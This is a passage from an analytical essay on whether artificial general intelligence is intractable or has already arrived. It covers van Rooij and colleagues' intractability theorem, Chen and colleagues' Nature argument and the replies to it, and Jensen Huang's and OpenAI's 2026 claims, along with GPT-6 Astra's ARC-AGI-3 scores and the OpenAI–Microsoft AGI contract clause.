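Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported another version of the claim from a talk that van Rooij gave before the paper came out. In that version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is more careful, because an assumption about which models to consider is one kind of inductive bias, and the wording leaves open that the right assumption would make the task feasible. But it is still a claim about learning human cognition,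 so it has the same gap as the published theorem. Later papers in cognitive science cite the theorem in its strong form, as having shown that scaling AI up to human cognition is intractable, but citing it doesn't supply the missing premise about human behaviour.

A more promising way to repair the argument would be to look for parts of human behaviour that are unlearnable. People can follow almost any set of instructions, including those for a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the message. A learner that saw only the messages and the codes would have no realistic chance of reproducing the function.

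Guerzhoy answers that people do such calculations with pen and paper, and that their written working could make the learning much easier. If the data also include the instructions, as they would if someone had published them, a learner could follow them just as the person did. Hiding the relevant information can always make a problem unlearnable. For example, neither a machine nor a human outsider could predict messages that someone has encoded with a secret random key. To repair the argument, one would need to find an important part of human behaviour that cannot be learned from reasonable data, and failing at it would have to do more than lower the average slightly.

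Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to parts of the mind, such as language, perception and reasoning. They argue that each deals with an unlimited range of situations, so the theorem covers them too. They add that nobody could build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of learning the pieces and putting them together would be a fast way of learning the whole. That inference is valid, but it assumes that the theorem about the whole mind is true.

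### Comparison with existing systems

The theorem seems to conflict with the success of language models. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that systems built by fast methods must fall short of even the low standard in AI-by-Learning. In their view, these systems look human-like only because people haven't tested them rigorously enough, and stricter tests keep revealing the difference.

AI-by-Learning requires only a small improvement on random choice, and this low standard is a problem for the defence. A program that chose strings of letters at random would almost never give a sensible English answer to a question, whereas language models routinely do. Careful tests can show that the models differ from people in many ways, but a system with such differences can still do vastly better than chance.

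Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can fit that description and still be right in almost all situations. A string of 100 binary digits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, so a system that erred in only one in a thousand would still be wrong in about 10²⁷ of them.

They could give a better answer, that intractability concerns what happens as n grows. A method may work on simple situations and fail on complex ones, and they do say that small cases may be solvable in practice. But the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be before the difficulty begins. If success on prompts thousands of words long doesn't count against the theorem, because the difficulty may begin at a larger n, then the theorem can't support their forecast for the next few decades either.

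### What the objection leaves open

Guerzhoy acknowledges that he doesn't show that a machine can learn human behaviour from data. People may never discover a suitable inductive bias. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They are right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Even if the mind is a computation, it doesn't follow that engineers will soon reproduce it, and making this point doesn't require a theorem.

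### Children and evolution

If no efficient method could learn human behaviour from examples, it would be hard to explain how children learn it. A child learns to speak like the people around her after hearing them talk for a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation, so on their view a child's brain is a computer that learns a large part of human behaviour from limited data. Children do more than passively receive samples, since they also ask questions, handle things and get corrected. Still, they are good evidence that some learner with the right bias can do much of what Ingenia is trying to do.

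A defender can reply that the child starts with a brain that evolution has prepared, and that finding such a brain is the intractable part. The difficulty then lies in evolution rather than in learning. Guerzhoy argues that if producing such creatures is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A defender who accepts neither has to find a relevant difference between what evolution did and what Ingenia is trying to do.

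Evolution could have produced human intelligence by accident. Guerzhoy mentions that a selection effect might explain it. If minds like ours arise on one planet in a trillion trillion, the only creatures who wonder about it live on such planets, so our existence is weak evidence about the odds. This is consistent, but it is a lot to assume in order to defend a theorem about machine learning. Evolution also solved the problem for just one size of brain, which proves nothing about how the difficulty grows with size, but engineers need only one success too.

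The best response is that evolution had a different task. Every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had about one chance in 8 × 10⁶⁷ of turning up, but this is remarkable only if the order matches one written down beforehand. Evolution had no target set in advance. It produced creatures that survived, and whatever they did became human behaviour. Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists, so its task could be intractable even though evolution needed no extraordinary luck.

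I think this comparison is fair up to a point, but Ingenia has an advantage over the card player because the data show what the target looks like.

A further drawback of the response is that it defends the theorem by distinguishing creating *some* general intelligence from reproducing *human* behaviour, which leaves open the possibility that the former is much easier.

### Human-like systems and other routes to AGI

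Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" AI, as if one result covered both human-like and human-level AI. Their formal task tests only for likeness. A program succeeds when it does something a human might do in the same situation, so behaviour no human could manage counts as a failure. If timing counts as part of the behaviour, a bookkeeping program that finishes perfect accounts in under a second would fail for being too fast.

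The task also restricts the source of information: Ingenia may use any method, but it must work from samples of human behaviour. AlphaZero learned from self-play instead, and a system that writes software can learn from whether its programs pass their tests. A sound proof that nobody can learn human behaviour from human data would not apply to systems that learn in these ways, or to programs that people design by hand. An engineer who wanted a machine to organise Gubrud's mine could score it by ore output and the number of injuries, neither of which is part of AI-by-Learning.

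## Claims that AGI has already been reached

If an existing system meets some definition of AGI, then AGI in that sense is possible, and any argument that no machine could meet that definition contains a mistake. This does not show that a machine could meet a stricter definition. For example, a machine that did most office work would not show that a machine could do all human work or understand any of that work.

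A claim that AGI has arrived needs a definition of AGI and evidence that a system meets it. In 2026 four academics, the head of the chip maker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI all made this claim, but only the academics supplied both a definition and evidence.

### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are generally intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said much the same in 2023 because of the range of tasks the models could attempt, but Chen and colleagues also claim a high level of performance. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their argument is roughly this:

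- We judge whether other people are generally intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
- We should judge machines by the same standard.
- Current models meet it, on stronger evidence than we ask of any individual person.
- So current models are generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues grade the evidence in tiers, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in a Turing test. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. Only revolutionary scientific discoveries would reach the superhuman tier. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the expert tier, and that hardly any human reaches the superhuman one.

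Some who claim that AGI has already been reached answer many objections by arguing that a person or other being with the same supposed defect could still be intelligent. Language models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. Models rarely act unless someone prompts them, but an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a single year.

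The answer about chess is correct if intelligence is defined by performance, but not if it is defined by learning. Chollet would count the faster learner as more intelligent, so Chen and colleagues have chosen a definition rather than refuted the objection. Nearly everyone can remember next week what happened today, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for this cognitive task. That may be a problem for Chen and colleagues' own definition, because "almost all" has to be loose enough to allow for such a failure.

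Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous raised other objections. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it an "anthropocentric bias" to expect the physical skills humans have. Chen and colleagues could reply that only cognitive tasks count. Will Conner thought they had misunderstood the concern about bodies. He said the concern is that general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, which Hawking did all his life.

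Tim Maudlin objected to the rule that we should judge people and machines alike. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock good imitations. Similarly, he argued that we can infer intelligence from a person's conversation because we know that people are built much as we are, and we don't have that knowledge about a computer. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from machines. Maudlin also argued that no output alone could be enough, because a lookup table like Block's could produce it. But nobody could build that table, so a real machine's output is still evidence.

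*Turing cycles* (2026), an essay replying to Chen and colleagues, criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip matters because people have given the longer phrase several specific meanings. A system could have flexible, general intelligence and still not meet OpenAI's definition, for instance because it can't work unsupervised.

### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

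*Nature* also published a short reply, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus set out its argument at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that Chen and colleagues mistake high test scores for general intelligence, and can claim that AGI has been reached only by weakening the term's historical meaning. In their account, AGI meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and attempts to define it by economically useful work came later.

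The history that Quattrociocchi and colleagues give is doubtful, because Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military operations. They also object to definitions based on behaviour, yet cite Legg and Hutter's measure, which is based entirely on behaviour, as a standard that current systems fail.

Their evidence is more convincing than their account of the history. In one experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident answer anyway. A test that counted only matching ratings would not have detected this difference.

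They take such cases to show that we must look beyond behaviour to the process behind it. Yet the experimenters found the difference by observing more behaviour. Their other example is pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, and there too, behavioural tests are enough to show that a pigeon can't do much else with the concept of a person. These cases support wider testing. They cast doubt on how thoroughly Chen and colleagues applied their method, but not on the method itself.

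### Jensen Huang's billion-dollar app

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI system would be able to do Huang's job of starting, growing and running a successful technology company. According to Sherwood News, Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had mentioned a company worth a billion dollars but hadn't said how long it had to last. He said it was "not out of the question" that an AI model could create a little app that billions of people used for a short time.

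This is a very low standard, and Huang claimed only that a machine might meet it. One hit would also be poor evidence of ability. Suppose an app released by an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a sensation. If 100,000 agents release one each, the chance of at least one sensation is about 63 per cent, even though each agent will almost certainly fail. Running a company for years requires recovering from mistakes, which a brief success doesn't test. Huang seemed to agree. R&D World quotes him as putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "0%", so by the standard in Fridman's question his answer was no.

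He made a second announcement in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, he posted that "AGI has arrived" and added that 400,000 graphics processors were coming online next. Nvidia sells those processors. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he did not define AGI this time, so his claim cannot be checked.

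### OpenAI's statements about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch on 3 September that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as predicting that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model.

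Brockman could have used the definition of AGI already in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim to have met that definition, though they do report progress towards autonomy. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with many steps. These scores don't show whether Astra outperforms people who do this work for a living, and the tests cover only a small part of the economy.

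Other statements from the company are hard to reconcile with the claim that the AGI era has already begun. Earlier in the year, Brockman had said that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Three days after the launch, the Chinese trade press article *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (钛媒体) reported that an OpenAI executive had said the company was 80 per cent of the way there and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. Such percentages mean little without an account of what remains to be done.

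Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different claim at a conference in Abu Dhabi later in the autumn. He said that AI had mostly been less clever than the best scientists at the start of the year and was now mostly cleverer. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* objects that he gave no specific evidence. This claim is also about how well AI does one kind of work. OpenAI's mathematical results are relevant to it, but a system could outperform every scientist and still be unable to do other kinds of work, such as running a school.

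### ARC-AGI-3

The best public evidence about Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It puts a system into a small turn-based game it has never seen, without instructions. The system has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, so memorized facts help little.

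About 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games before the launch. People can solve all of the games, but machines at first could solve almost none. The best score by a leading model at the release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

In September Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

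| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and to condense the record when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

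The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness is the fair way to compare models because it treats every company's model alike. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent, an eightfold rise. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra achieved using the adapter. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. OpenAI made a similar case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to solve the games on the standard harness too.

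With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for only those people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it hasn't.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. A person learning to manage a warehouse has none of these advantages. The result shows human-level efficiency at learning one family of skills, but the definition covers every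 skill a human can acquire.

That is still enough to refute the simple prediction that machines will fail whenever a task is new. Astra had not seen the test games and nobody told it the rules, but it worked them out. Developers can practise on the public games, so the hidden ones were not wholly unfamiliar in type, but the same is true of most new tasks people meet at work. The result doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's narrower prediction about open-ended situations, because games with fixed rules can't test it.

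### Reliability and the creative spark

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by one part of the result, the compact code Astra wrote itself while playing for the objects in the game, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build them. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check.

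Small error rates compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. A person who is unsure can say so and ask a colleague, whereas the models in the news-source experiment tended to answer confidently regardless. This unreliability counts directly against the claim that AGI has been reached under OpenAI's definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy, but less so under Chen and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require the system to work alone.

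Some people set the standard for AGI too high. *Entrepreneur* quotes the view that AGI is the point at which "you can trust the output without checking", but human professionals also have their work checked. Companies hire auditors to check accountants, and editors check writers.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. In the first remark he was presumably talking only about the tasks he gives Astra, since it would be odd to complain about a machine that could do everything an experienced researcher can, and faster. Such a machine would be human-level at research. The lack of a creative spark is a more serious objection if it means that Astra can't find problems worth working on. That would matter under a definition of AGI that covers all human intellectual work, but much less under one that covers most paid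 work, since a lot of that work is routine.

### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of the "AI effect", the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this charge in its title. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary of intelligence after each success, first at chess, then at Go and then at conversation. He adds that the leading companies are now trying to erase that boundary, an accusation the critics make in reply.

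Changing a test for general intelligence after a machine passes it is sometimes justified. Someone who believed in 1990 that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion was proved wrong in 1997 by Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Keeping the old test would have meant calling Deep Blue generally intelligent. The change is suspicious when the critic's only reason for it is that a machine passed.

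Dates help to tell these cases apart. In a March 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of Turing tests. A critic who rejected the test only after this result would need to explain why they hadn't done so earlier, but Block had argued in 1981 that passing wasn't enough for intelligence. ARC Prize likewise set out the limits of its benchmark before any model did well on it. On the other side, Huang chose his criterion while answering the question, and relied on a detail that Fridman had left out.

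### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract terms that, for several years, made a great deal of money depend on the meaning of "AGI". In 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was much too vague for such a contract. A 2023 agreement, which reporters learned about in December 2024, reportedly added the $100 billion profit threshold, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to.

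Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. That account is hard to reconcile with the profit threshold, which would have left OpenAI much less room for judgement. Either way, OpenAI had an interest in a lax definition and Microsoft in a strict one, because a lax definition would free OpenAI from Microsoft sooner.

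In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or 2030, whichever came first. It also got rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition and the procedure unchanged.

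The latest version of the contract removed the AGI trigger. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude from this wording that the AGI clause is gone. Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract, so no panel had to agree with him when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

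The announcement itself is weak evidence, since OpenAI could gain attention from it and faced no test under the contract. The claim may still be true, because a company can profit from a true statement. Critics who have predicted failure for years also have reputations to protect.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more generally that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term. They say it doesn't refer to any one kind of technology and helps companies sell products by suggesting that the products resemble people. "AGI" can be used the same way. Someone who says AGI has been reached can defend the claim with a weak definition, such as being able to make an app that is popular for a month, while investors and customers take the claim to mean that machines can now do any job.

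Their argument explains why some people might prefer to leave the term vague, but it can't show that every claim to have reached AGI is empty. Chen and colleagues stated their definition, so Story could point to where their own argument seems to depart from it.
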